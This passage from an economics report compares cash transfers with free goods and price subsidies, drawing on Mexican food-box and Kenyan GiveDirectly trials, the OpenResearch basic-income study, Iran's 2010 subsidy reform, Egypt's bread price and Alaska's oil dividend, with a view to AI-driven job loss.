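The table's figures also depend on landlords passing on the saving, which they would do only if builders could add homes. Where a city caps the number of homes, rent depends on what tenants will pay for the existing ones. Cheaper construction would then leave the rent at \$3,000, and the \$600 saved would raise the value of the land. If the city loosened the cap, the same saving would lead to more building and rents would fall. Upzoning would also allow taller buildings, which need less land per home, so robots and upzoning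 together would lower rents more than either could alone.

Some people who lose their jobs might no longer need to live where land is expensive, since much of what tenants pay for in an expensive city is access to well-paid work. Someone who lives on a government payment could move to the cheap city and save more than \$1,800 a month. If many people did so, rents would fall in the expensive city but rise in the cheap one unless it built homes for the newcomers. Moving also means leaving relatives, friends and doctors, which people who need daily care may not be able to do.

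### Taxing land to pay for transfers

A government can tax the value of land, but not buildings, to recover some of what landowners gain. The American writer Henry George popularized this idea in 1879. A tax on buildings discourages construction, but a land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. An owner who owes \$900 a month in tax on a plot that rents for \$1,800 still earns more by renting it out than by leaving it empty, because the tax is due either way. The owner also can't pass the tax on to the tenant, because the rent is already as high as tenants will pay.

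The tax can also recover transfer money that has gone to landlords. In the town where nobody could build, a \$200 payment to every tenant raised rents by \$200. A tax of half of all income from land would return \$100 of that to the government, which could use it to support people again. The podcast Economics Explored suggests using a land value tax to fund the infrastructure that denser neighborhoods need, which would also address the complaint about traffic.

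Landowners would strongly oppose a land tax because their land would lose value as soon as the tax was announced. If buyers want a return of 5% a year, a plot that earns \$21,600 a year is worth \$432,000. A permanent tax of half that income would lower its value to \$216,000, and someone who bought the plot a year earlier would lose as much as a family that had owned it for a century. Assessors would also have to value the land separately from the building on it. Still, a land tax would suit an economy with little paid work better than a wage tax would, because its revenue would grow if machines made most other things cheap and people spent more of their income on land.

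## Cash compared with free goods in Mexico, Kenya and the United States

A rent subsidy raises rents where builders cannot build more housing. Unrestricted cash could raise food prices in the same way. A government could instead hand out food, which economists call in-kind provision. In late 2003 the Mexican government began an experiment that allows a direct comparison of cash and food.

### Boxes of food in Mexican villages

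The government's food program served about 5,000 very poor villages. For the experiment, it chose 208 villages in southern Mexico at random. Half of the villages received monthly boxes of food, a quarter received cash and a quarter received nothing. About 89% of households qualified. Trucks brought in the boxes, which held corn flour, rice, beans, pasta, biscuits, powdered milk, oil and a few extras such as canned fish. A box would have cost 206 pesos (about \$20) in village shops. The cash payment was 150 pesos, the wholesale cost of the same food.

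The government wanted to study people's diets, but its surveyors also recorded shop prices. Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, used those records to compare the villages one to two years after the program began. The boxes lowered the shop prices of the foods they contained by 3.7%, while cash raised them by a statistically insignificant 0.2%. The gap between boxes and cash is better established than either effect alone, and it varied a lot between villages:

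| Villages | Price of boxed foods with boxes, compared with cash |
|---|---|
| All | 3.9% lower |
| Poorer and more remote half | about 5% lower |
| Richer and less remote half | under 3% lower (not significant) |
| Shops have market power | 5.5% lower |
| Shops have no market power | no difference |
| Prices do not follow Mexico City's | 6.3% lower |
| Prices follow Mexico City's | 0.6% lower (not significant) |

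The price gap did not appear to shrink over the 22 months of data. But it was limited to the foods in the box. Villagers spent about five times as much on other foods, and the prices of those foods were about the same in both groups.

### How free food lowers prices

Both cash and free food make people richer, so they want to buy more. But free food also replaces some of what they would have bought, so shops lose customers. How much prices change depends on how many shops compete.

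Suppose that people in an invented village buy $30 - p$ sacks of rice a week when a sack costs $p$ dollars, and that shops pay \$10 for each sack. Cash makes villagers want two more sacks at any price. A free delivery of six sacks also makes them want two more, but it replaces six that they would have bought, so demand at the shops falls by four. The Cournot model, used earlier for insulin, gives these prices:

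| Number of shops | No program | Cash | Free rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $21.00 | $18.00 |
| 4 | $14.00 | $14.40 | $13.20 |
| 20 | $10.95 | $11.05 | $10.76 |

With one shop, free rice makes a sack \$3 cheaper than cash does. With 20 shops the difference is 29 cents.

A typical village in the experiment had only a handful of food shops, and the poorer villages had fewer. Shop owners told the researchers that when demand rises suddenly, they buy expensive extra stock in a neighboring town, but if the rise lasts, they can order more from their distributors. Restocking costs should therefore have returned to normal within two years, so the lasting price gap suggests weak competition.

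Cash had a smaller effect partly because people spread it over many products. Recipients spent 17% of it on the foods in the box, 50% on other food and 33% on everything else.

Free goods lower prices only if the government brings in more supply. A voucher adds demand without adding goods, much as a housing allowance does. Cunha and colleagues cite evidence that American grocery stores charge more at the time of the month when food stamp recipients shop more.

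### Choice and waste

The usual objection to free goods is that people get things they don't want. The boxes held almost nine times as much powdered milk as the villagers would otherwise have consumed, and the milk made up more than a third of the box's value. Cunha and colleagues estimate what a box was worth to the household that received it:

| Part of the box | Shop price (pesos) | Worth to the household (pesos) |
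|---|---|---|
| Food it would have bought anyway | 116 | 116 |
| Extra food it ate | 35 | 12 |
| Food it probably resold | 55 | 18 |
| **Whole box** | **206** | **146** |

The last column is based on the assumption that households valued the extra and resold food at a third of its shop price. The one-third figure is a guess, but some discount is reasonable because people would not have bought that food at full price.

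The government could buy food more cheaply than villagers could, which made up for much of the waste. A box cost it 150 pesos plus 30 for delivery, and each peso it spent was worth 81 centavos to the household. Cash cost 150 pesos plus 20 to distribute, so each peso was worth 88 centavos. In the poorer half of the villages, lower prices were worth another 28 pesos a month to a household that got boxes instead of cash. This raises the value of the boxes there to 97 centavos per peso, more than cash, but the 28-peso estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could easily be zero.

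Lower prices also hurt sellers. Three quarters of the households produced some food themselves, and there is tentative evidence that cash helped these households more than food boxes did. But when a shop without competitors has to lower its markup, the village as a whole can gain, because people buy food they would not have bought at the higher price.

Free goods also keep their value when prices rise, unlike a fixed payment, because a box with two kilograms of rice still holds two kilograms. Little is wasted when the government gives people less of a staple than they already use. The box held 29% of the beans villagers normally ate, so most families bought fewer beans. Medical care is harder to provide in equal amounts because people's needs differ so much.

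### \$1,000 for poor households in Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly ran a much larger cash program in western Kenya between 2014 and 2017. It gave about \$1,000 each to more than 10,500 households with thatched roofs, a sign of poverty. About a third of local households qualified. The money came in three installments over eight months and equaled 75% of a recipient household's annual spending.

Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, designed the trial to measure effects on people who received no cash as well as those who did. They divided 653 villages into groups. In randomly chosen groups, GiveDirectly paid the poor households in two thirds of the villages, and in the other groups it paid the poor households in one third. This let the researchers compare places with a lot of cash nearby to places with little. Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers,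 co-founded GiveDirectly, but the team published its main measures in advance, which limited its freedom to pick flattering results.

About a year and a half after the payments began, recipients and their neighbors who received nothing were both spending 13% more than they would have otherwise. The neighbors had not borrowed more, and gifts from recipients were too small to explain the increase. Most of the neighbors' extra income came from wages, apparently because employers paid more per hour. Sales at local businesses rose by 65% in villages that received cash and by 48% in those that did not.

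Recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar, and about 76 cents became income for people in the area. Those people spent most of it locally too, and so on. If each round passes on a share $m$ of the money, the total local income that a dollar creates is

$$m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{m}{1-m}$$

With $m = 0.76$, this is about \$3.20. Egger and colleagues added up the actual changes in spending and income and got about \$2.50.

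### Idle mills and low inflation

In the areas that received cash, the payments came to about 16% of a year's economic output at their peak, but prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Surveyors recorded the prices of 70 products in 61 markets every month. Even when the most cash was arriving, the estimated increase was below 1%. Some goods that are hard to transport rose by 0.2% to 0.3% in the most isolated markets.

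Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had spare time and equipment. The average business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour, and many shops and workshops had no staff except the owner. A miller who spends most of the morning waiting can grind another customer's corn at little extra expense. The researchers call this explanation speculative, but it fits the evidence that sales grew with little new investment and no new firms opening. A main road also crosses the area, so traders could bring in goods from elsewhere.

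Land was different because nobody could supply more of it. Households that received no cash reported land prices about 14% higher as a result of the program, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. Because the study compared markets with one another, it could also have missed a price increase that spread evenly across the whole area. Cash may also raise prices more elsewhere. Egger and colleagues cite a study of cash payments in the Philippines that found price increases of 5% to 7% for protein-rich foods.

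### \$1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

American organizations have run more than 250 trials of regular cash payments in the past decade, according to Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026). OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, studied one of the most generous trials, partly because Altman believed people might need a basic income if AI replaced them at work. University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports that OpenAI funded \$24 million of the almost \$40 million in payments.

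The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes. A randomly chosen 1,000 of them received \$1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and the other 2,000 received \$50 a month. Participants' household income had averaged \$29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, updated January 2026) reports that the larger payment lowered the share of people in the labor market by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. For every extra dollar received, a household earned 28 cents less. The larger payment was \$11,400 a year more than the smaller one, so the average household earned about \$3,200 less but still had about \$8,200 more overall.

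Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the trial found no significant effect on how many earned degrees or started businesses. Unemployed recipients stayed out of work for 8.6 months on average, compared with 7.8 months in the control group. The largest effects were on spending. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that more than half of the additional spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport.

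The payments did not significantly improve physical health. Recipients felt better in the first year, but in the second and third years their well-being was about the same as the control group's. Vivalt and colleagues note that 2025 papers from the same trial found this pattern for stress, mental health and financial health too. The pandemic may have made the first year unusual. Recipients whose well-being showed no lasting improvement may still have benefited from a bigger food budget or fewer hours at a tiring job.

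Cash does not always reduce work. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026) reproduces the summary of a review of 72 cash programs in low- and middle-income countries, which found that people worked more on average. Poor farmers may need money for tools or seed before they can work more, while an American employee can more easily use cash to work less. But several smaller American programs, including one that paid new mothers \$333 a month, had no measurable effect on employment.

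The OpenResearch trial cannot show whether cash raises prices. Its 1,000 recipients lived among millions of other people in 19 counties, including those around Dallas and Chicago, so landlords and grocers had no reason to charge more because of them.

### Paying a whole country

Recipients in Texas and Illinois knew that their payments would end after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. A permanent payment might reduce work more, and the effect on earnings did grow during the trial. A larger drop in work would matter a lot while most tax revenue still comes from wages. If machines did most of the work, people working less would do the economy little harm.

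The trials also did not test the effects of raising the money for the payments. Donors from outside the area funded the Kenyan program, so recipients could buy more without anyone nearby paying higher taxes. The program came to less than 0.1% of Kenya's national output, too little for the central bank to respond to. Paying every American \$1,000 a month would cost about \$4.1 trillion a year, roughly 13% of the economy. That is close to the Kenyan program's share of local output, but most of the money for a nationwide program, like Iran's, has to come from within the country.

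As with rents, the effect on the price of any necessity would depend on how readily sellers could supply more. In a competitive market, the price rises by approximately

$$\frac{g}{\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_d}$$

percent. Here $g$ is the percentage by which people want to buy more at the old price. For each 1% that the price rises, sellers supply $\varepsilon_s$ percent more and buyers cut their purchases by $\varepsilon_d$ percent. In these invented cases $\varepsilon_d$ is 0.5:

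| Necessity | $g$ | $\varepsilon_s$ | Price increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 6% | 5.5 | 1% |
| Housing where building is easy | 6% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Housing where nobody can build | 6% | 0 | 12% |
| Any of these, if the payment only replaces lost wages | 0% | any | 0% |

How a government raises the money affects $g$. The effect is largest if the government creates the money, as in Musk's plan. If it taxes people who would have bought the same necessities, their lower spending offsets most of the increase. A tax on wealthy people falls in between, because they would have saved much of the money or spent it on other things. Such a tax raises demand for food and ordinary homes, and their prices stay higher until producers of luxuries switch to necessities.

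Mass job loss would create idle capacity. Laid-off cooks and carers could serve more customers, as the Kenyan millers did, so cash would be less likely to raise the price of meals or care. It could still raise the price of land, electricity (which data centers also use), and anything with only a few sellers. For a medicine like insulin, the Mexican results support free supply over cash, if the government can make the medicine or buy it cheaply.

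Political decisions could also reduce what recipients keep. Illinois passed a law so that participants in the OpenResearch trial would not lose food stamps, cash welfare or child care aid because of the payments, while Texas protected only Medicaid and energy assistance. Without such rules, a government can take back part of a new payment by cutting older benefits. Recipients could not extend the program, and the payments stopped on schedule. In *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, Bartik, Broockman and colleagues planned to track the effects until March 2026, more than two years after the last payment.

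In Kenya, recipients' neighbors benefited because businesses paid local people to meet the extra demand. Suppose instead that automated shops with distant owners made most of the sales, and only 20 cents of each dollar spent became local income. If recipients still spent 93 cents of each dollar, $m$ would fall from 0.76 to about 0.19, and a dollar of cash would create 23 cents of local income instead of \$3.20. Most of the money would go to the shops' owners, and the government would have to tax them to pay it out again.

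## Iran's replacement of cheap fuel and bread with cash payments

In December 2010 Iran's government sharply increased the prices of fuel, electricity, water and bread, which it had held down for decades, and began paying almost every resident a monthly sum in cash. It raised most of the money for these payments by charging more for fuel. This is the closest any country has come to replacing cheap necessities with income transfers nationwide.

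### Why Iran gave up cheap fuel

Before the reform, a liter of rationed gasoline cost about 10 US cents. Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin (2011) report in *Iran–The Chronicles of the Subsidy Reform* that drivers wasted gasoline, smugglers sold it in neighboring countries, and Iran had to import it despite being a major oil exporter. Farzin was the deputy minister in charge of the reform, so their IMF paper is partly an insider's account. They estimate that the price increases removed \$50 billion to \$60 billion a year in subsidies. Most of this was revenue the state had forgone by selling fuel at home for less than foreign buyers would pay.

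The economist Salehi-Isfahani (2014), in *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment*, doubts that cutting waste or easing the budget was the main motive for the reform, because oil revenue was at its height when serious discussion began around 2007. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad wanted to redistribute income, and cheap fuel did that badly. The richest tenth of Iranians got 2.5 times as much per person from the subsidies as the poorest tenth, and about 15 times as much from cheap gasoline. But subsidized goods made up more than 6% of the poorest tenth's spending and only 2% of the richest tenth's, so higher prices without compensation would have hurt the poor most.

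The table gives fuel prices in rials per liter, at a time when 10,000 rials were worth about one dollar.

| Fuel | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline within the monthly ration | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Gasoline beyond the ration | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Diesel for transport and farming, limited amounts | 165 | 1,500 |
| Diesel at the full price | 165 | 3,500 |

Bread prices doubled, and in return each person got 455,000 rials a month, or about \$45. The government had meant to pay only poorer families, but it could not reliably identify them, so it paid everyone who applied. The payments came to 29% of the median household's income, according to *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2017). After higher energy bills, they were worth 44% of income to the poorest fifth and 3% to the richest fifth (IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?*).

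The government began depositing the first payments in people's bank accounts in October, weeks before it raised prices. About 61 million people could see the money but could not use it until the day of the increase. Bolivia and Pakistan tried to raise energy prices within days of Iran, but both gave up after mass opposition. Iran had no such unrest, probably partly because people were afraid after officials had spent months warning them not to protest.

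### Less poverty and no less work

Salehi-Isfahani used a poverty line of \$5 a day, adjusted for local prices. The Gini index in the last column measures inequality in spending, from 0 if everyone spends the same to 1 if one person does all the spending.

| Iranian year beginning in March | Poor, whole country | Poor, rural areas | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10.2% | 13.4% | 0.421 |
| 2010 | 7.8% | 10.3% | 0.415 |
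| 2011 | 5.2% | 6.3% | 0.382 |
| 2012 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0.375 |

Payments began only in the last three months of the 2010 survey year, so they can't explain much of the first drop in poverty. They are the most likely explanation for the gains poor families made afterward. The economy was stagnating and median spending was about the same in 2012 as in 2009, but spending near the bottom (the 10th percentile) was 30% higher and spending near the top (the 90th) was 7% lower. *Cash Transfers and Consumption of the Poor* (Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour) found that poor families also bought more food rich in protein and vitamins.

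Many Iranians believed that the money made poor people lazy. To test this, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei compared changes in work among households that got the money on time with changes among the about 30% of households that had registered too late for the first three months of payments. They also followed the same people from one year to the next to see whether those who gained most relative to their income reduced their work more. They found no reduction in work except among young people, who had weak ties to the labor market. Service workers appear to have worked longer hours, perhaps because some used the money to expand a business.

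The comparison with late registrants is weaker because the government had promised them back pay, so a family that trusted the promise could have started working less before any money arrived. Mostafavi Dehzooei, in *Cash transfers and labor supply*, an earlier version from his dissertation, argues that Iranians had little reason to trust such promises and that poor families could hardly borrow against them. Both tests cover only about the first year. Still, the payment was larger relative to a poor Iranian family's income than the OpenResearch payment was in Texas and Illinois, where recipients did work less. Many poor Iranians worked for themselves and lacked capital, which may explain why they responded differently.

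### Inflation undoes both halves of the swap

The law had assigned households about half of the revenue from higher prices, but the payments cost more than all of it. In the year from March 2012, the program took in 303 trillion rials and paid out 413 trillion, and the government printed money to cover the difference. Musk's proposal to create money for checks relies on output growing quickly, but Iran's output was not growing.

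But the shortfall was about 1% of the economy, so it explains only part of the inflation that followed. The government also printed money for a larger housing program. In 2012 tighter sanctions cut oil exports by half, and the currency collapsed. Inflation reached 35% in 2013, according to the Economic Research Forum's *From energy subsidies to universal basic income* (2017).

Parliament responded by refusing further increases in fuel prices. Fuel prices stayed at their December 2010 level in rials while other prices rose, so fuel became cheap again. The price of gasoline beyond the ration fell from about \$0.70 a liter after the reform to about \$0.25 by early 2014. By 2019 energy subsidies had returned to \$58.7 billion a year, according to an IMF estimate that the World Bank (2023) cites.

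The payment also stayed at 455,000 rials. The next table shows how much that amount could still buy. The figures are approximate because they combine the price rise over the first five years from Enami and Lustig (2018), in *The Wrecking Force of Inflation*, with the official price index for later years from Tajmazinani (2024), in *Challenges for food subsidy reform*.

| Date | Price level | What the payment bought |
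|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 100 | 100% |
| 2016–17 | 237 | 42% |
| May 2017 | 248 | 40% |
| May 2018 | 270 | 37% |
| May 2019 | 407 | 25% |
| May 2020 | 494 | 20% |
| May 2021 | 721 | 14% |
| May 2022 | 1,004 | 10% |

Prices rose by about 24% a year on average, a rate that halves the value of a fixed sum in a little over three years. According to the World Bank, the regular payment fell from 30% of the poorest fifth's income in 2011 to 7% in 2020. Over the same period, poverty on the World Bank's higher line of \$6.85 a day rose from 20.0% to 28.1%. The Bank attributes a 10.7 percentage point increase to the shrinking payment alone, which pensions and later top-ups partly offset.

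Pensions kept their value because the government raised them with the cost of living. They went mostly to better-off households, making up 27% of the richest fifth's income in 2020 and 7% of the poorest fifth's.

In his 2018 budget, President Hassan Rouhani proposed ending the cash payment. Parliament overturned the plan, and the proposal may have helped set off protests that winter, according to IGC. By then inflation had removed about 60% of the payment's value.

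### Gasoline protests and food coupons

In November 2019 the government raised the price of rationed gasoline overnight from 10,000 to 15,000 rials a liter, and charged 30,000 beyond the ration. Protests spread across the country, and security forces killed hundreds of people. The rationed price had risen far more in 2010, when it quadrupled. But this time people saw no compensation in their accounts beforehand, and the payment from the previous reform had lost about three quarters of its value. Both probably made the promise of new payments less convincing, though sanctions had also made people poorer and angrier.

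The poorer 70% of households received the new money as a top-up. The World Bank estimates that poverty would have risen by another 4.1 percentage points without it.

Iran also subsidized food. From 2018 the government sold dollars to importers of food and other basic goods at 42,000 rials each, which by May 2022 was about a seventh of the market rate. The policy used up about $100 billion in four years, yet food prices rose almost fivefold, faster than prices in general. Importers could buy goods with the cheap dollars and sell them at close to market prices. Tajmazinani quotes an Iranian economist's estimate that brokers and billionaires captured about 60% of the benefit.

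In May 2022 President Ebrahim Raisi replaced the cheap dollars for most foods with cash payments. The poorest 30% of the population got 4 million rials a month each, the next 60% got 3 million, and the richest 10% got nothing. For the poorest, this restored almost 90% of the 2010 payment's original purchasing power. But the new payments were also fixed in rials, and prices rose by a record 12.2% in the month to June 21 (Al-Monitor's *Unprecedented inflation hammers Iran* (2022)). By April 2025 the payments were worth only \$3.74 to \$5, and the government planned to drop about 18 million recipients, according to Iran International.

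Around the start of 2026, during nationwide protests over the falling rial, the government offered every citizen another 10 million rials a month, or about \$7, to spend only on listed goods (Washington Examiner's *Iran rolls out $7 payments to quell affordability protests*). In 2022, parliament had asked for a voucher that would buy a set basket of food at fixed prices and so keep its value, like the Mexican food boxes. The 2026 coupon is worth a sum of money, so it loses value as cash does. A member of parliament complained that the government was expanding the list from 11 items to dozens, including bottled water in some places, instead of raising the amount (Radio Farda's *غلبه گرانی بر ارزش کالابرگ*).

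Reports from autumn 2026 describe a program under severe strain. Several come from Iran News Update, an opposition site, including Miller's (2026) *Iran Regime’s Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion*, which reports that the government delayed a promised increase and that 15 million people could lose the coupon. Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026) reports that a larger coupon was in preparation. *Iran Turns to Advance Payments of Welfare Benefits* (Hakam, 2026) reports that by late November the government was offering credit against future benefits. *Iran’s Soaring Food Inflation and Medicine Crisis Push Workers and Pensioners Deeper* (Amiri, 2026) puts food inflation above 113%, and at that rate a fixed coupon buys less than half as much food after a year. War, sanctions and an American blockade caused much of this,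 and indexing the coupon would not have made food less scarce.

The government was much more cautious about gasoline. In December 2025 it kept the two existing prices and added a third, 50,000 rials a liter, for drivers who used more than 160 liters a month. At the exchange rate implied by the \$7 coupon, rationed gasoline then cost about one US cent a liter, a tenth of its price before the 2010 reform.

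### Egypt's five-piastre loaf

Egypt kept the price of subsidized bread fixed for much longer. From 1989 until June 2024, a loaf of subsidized flatbread cost 5 piastres, a twentieth of an Egyptian pound (Jovanovic and Glauber 2024, *Egypt increases price of subsidized bread for the first time since 1989*). The price stayed the same through a revolution in 2011 and a coup in 2013. Governments remembered January 1977, when President Anwar Sadat raised the prices of subsidized staples. Dozens of people died in riots, and he reversed the increases within days.

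By 2024 a loaf cost the state 125 piastres to produce, and Egypt was making about 100 billion loaves a year, according to Egypt Today's *Egypt increases subsidized bread price to 20 piasters* (2024). After decades of delay, the government quadrupled the price to 20 piastres. At that output, the increase cuts the annual subsidy by an eighth, from 120 billion pounds to 105 billion.

About 71 million of Egypt's 106 million people used the bread subsidy (*Egypt hikes subsidized bread price for first time in decades* (2024)). Each could buy five loaves a day (Zawya's *Why Egypt's price rise on subsidised bread matters*). For a family of four that bought its full allowance, the monthly bread bill rose from 30 pounds to 120. The extra 90 pounds was less than \$2, but many households could not easily afford it, according to Arab News' *Egyptians struggle with first bread subsidy cut in decades* (2024).

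The fixed price caused other problems. Bread was so cheap that some people fed it to their animals, and before a reform in 2014 some bakers resold their subsidized flour. In 2020 the government also saved money in a less visible way, by cutting the official weight of a loaf from 110 to 90 grams. Buyers still paid 5 piastres but got 18% less bread, which raised the price per kilogram by 22%.

### Why a fixed price lasts longer than a fixed payment

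Suppose Egypt replaced the current subsidy with 105 piastres in cash for each loaf in a family's allowance. At first neither the family nor the state would notice much difference. The table shows what each would pay, in piastres, for a loaf if the cost of making it doubled.

| | Now | After costs double |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a loaf | 125 | 250 |
| **With a fixed price,** the family pays | 20 | 20 |
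| and the state pays | 105 | 230 |
| **With fixed cash,** the family pays | 20 | 145 |
| and the state pays | 105 | 105 |

When inflation makes bread more expensive to supply, a government that sells it at a fixed price has to raise that price to avoid the extra cost. Everyone who buys bread learns of the increase on the same morning, and protesters can point to its date and size and blame a minister. If the government pays a fixed amount of cash instead, it avoids the extra cost by doing nothing. Families lose purchasing power gradually, and the loss looks like the fault of shopkeepers or the central bank. Egypt's ration cards provide both bread at a fixed price and 50 pounds per person a month for other groceries, an amount that buys less each year unless the government raises it.

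Iranians' reaction to Rouhani's plan suggests that people defend the stated amount of a payment much as they defend a price. A law that automatically raises the payment with prices would protect its buying power too, as happened with Iranian pensions. The state would then need revenue that also grows with prices. Iran could have raised this revenue by increasing fuel prices and the payment together each year, but Parliament had blocked further increases in fuel prices.

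Bloomberg's *Egypt raises subsidized bread price for first time in decades* reports that Egypt's government is considering a switch from subsidized bread to cash payments. That would let families choose what to buy and remove the reason to feed subsidized bread to animals. Unless the payments rose with prices, it would also shift the risk of inflation from the state to the people least able to bear it.

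### Cheap to buy but not cheap to provide

Both countries kept prices low at the state's expense, not through cheap production. Egypt pays most of the cost of every loaf and imports much of its wheat, so its spending depends on world prices. Iran's fuel is a less obvious case because its oil costs little to pump, and the old fuel prices roughly covered the cost of production. But the state could have sold each liter that Iranians burned abroad for several times the price.

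Both countries' experience is therefore better evidence of how governments share out money than of whether technical progress can keep prices low. A bigger bread subsidy left Egypt less to spend on everything else. The treasury could end the subsidy without making bread more expensive only if a loaf cost 20 piastres to produce.

Electricity could become like Iranian gasoline if data centers outbid households for it. A state that owned the power plants would then give up revenue every year by keeping household bills low, even if the power cost little to generate.

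## Alaska's oil dividend

Since 1982 Alaska has paid almost every resident, children included, a yearly share of the earnings of a state investment fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. Oil revenue started the fund, and many plans for sharing the profits of AI copy this model. According to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026), the fund was worth \$86.3 billion, or about \$116,000 per resident. Alaska has a formula that raises the dividend as the fund earns more, whereas Iran fixed its payment in rials and let inflation erode it. Alaska's formula is still law, but no dividend since 2015 has matched the amount it sets.

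### From oil royalties to a check

In the 1970s Alaska's legislators quickly spent an early oil windfall of nearly \$900 million. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to require the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund (amendment quoted in full in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, 2017). The state may invest this principal but may not spend it without another constitutional amendment.

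The fund owns a wide range of public and private assets, so its earnings depend more on financial markets than on the year's oil price. Jones and Marinescu (2022) report in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* that oil revenue fell from 12.2% of the fund's value in 1982 to 0.6% in 2016.

The legislature's first dividend plan, in 1980, would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck it down for treating residents unequally, and in 1982 the state paid everyone \$1,000 instead. Later dividends followed this formula:

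$$D = \frac{0.5 \times 0.21 \times (I_1 + I_2 + I_3 + I_4 + I_5)}{N}$$

Here $I_1$ to $I_5$ are the fund's net income in each of the last five years and $N$ is the number of eligible residents. The formula sets aside slightly more than half of an average year's income, and using five years smooths out market swings. For 2016, five years of income came to about \$13.1 billion, so the formula set aside \$1.38 billion. Divided among 638,000 people, that is about \$2,160 each, or roughly \$2,100 after administrative and other costs.

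### The 2016 veto

Alaskans received \$1,022 each, less than half of that. Oil prices had crashed in 2014, and the state was running deficits of nearly \$3 billion a year, according to *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, an analysis by the legislature's nonpartisan Legislative Finance Division. In 2016 the legislature approved the full formula amount, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of it, leaving \$696 million. The legislature could have overridden him with the votes of three quarters of its members, but did not.

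One serving and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution bans "dedicated" revenue, meaning money that the state must spend on one purpose every year, because its framers wanted legislators to compare all spending in each budget. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund and directed the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the state had to pay the dividend automatically and the governor could not veto it.

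The court unanimously disagreed in 2017. It read the exception as covering money that goes into the fund, but not income that comes out. It ruled that without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

The ruling gave the legislature no new power. Legislators had voted on the dividend money every year since 1982, apparently because they feared an automatic payment would be unconstitutional. For more than three decades the dividend looked like a right because oil revenue paid for nearly all other state spending and nobody had much reason to cut it.

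The state keeps the fund's income in a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by an ordinary budget vote. The constitution stops legislators from spending the fund's principal but lets them decide who benefits from the income.

### Two claims on the same money

In 2018 the legislature began using the fund to pay for state services as well. Under the new law, the state can withdraw 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. The withdrawal limit for the budget year that began in July 2026 was \$4.0 billion, almost two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. But legislators didn't repeal the old dividend formula or decide how to divide the withdrawal, so the law now calls for more than the state can pay.

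The table compares the budget for the year starting July 2025, before later additions, with the one Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed for the following year. Figures are in millions of dollars and come from the Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026).

| | Dividend of $1,000 | Dividend set by formula |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the fund | 3,799 | 3,997 |
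| Oil, taxes and other revenue | 2,183 | 2,209 |
| Services and construction | 5,349 | 5,380 |
| Dividends | 685 | 2,366 |
| **Deficit** | **52** | **1,540** |

The formula dividend would have cost almost as much as the state's general spending on education and health combined. The state's main savings account could have covered the deficit for about two years.

The Juneau Empire reports that since the court's ruling, legislators have usually reduced the dividend to what the state can pay without using savings. The budget staff call the dividend a "shock absorber" because it rises and falls with oil revenue while services stay fairly steady. According to the Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025), dividends accounted for 38% of the withdrawal in the first year of the new law and 25% in the year beginning July 2024. The following year, they accounted for 18%.

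The next table compares the dividends paid with the amounts the formula would have given. Payment figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, and the 2026 figure comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The formula amounts are estimates from several sources, including the Anchorage Daily News (2017), Fortune (2025) and two columns by Brad Keithley, who campaigns for full dividends: *What would the amount of the PFD have been* and *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026).

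| Year | Paid | Formula amount | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 | 100% |
| 2016 | $1,022 | about $2,100 | 49% |
| 2017 | $1,100 | about $2,300 | 48% |
| 2024 | $1,702 | about $3,600 | 47% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $3,800 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | about $3,900 | 31% |

The budget staff's estimate for 2026 was slightly lower, at \$3,700. One-time energy relief makes up \$298 of the 2024 payment and \$200 of the 2026 payment. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

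### Schools, services and the missing income tax

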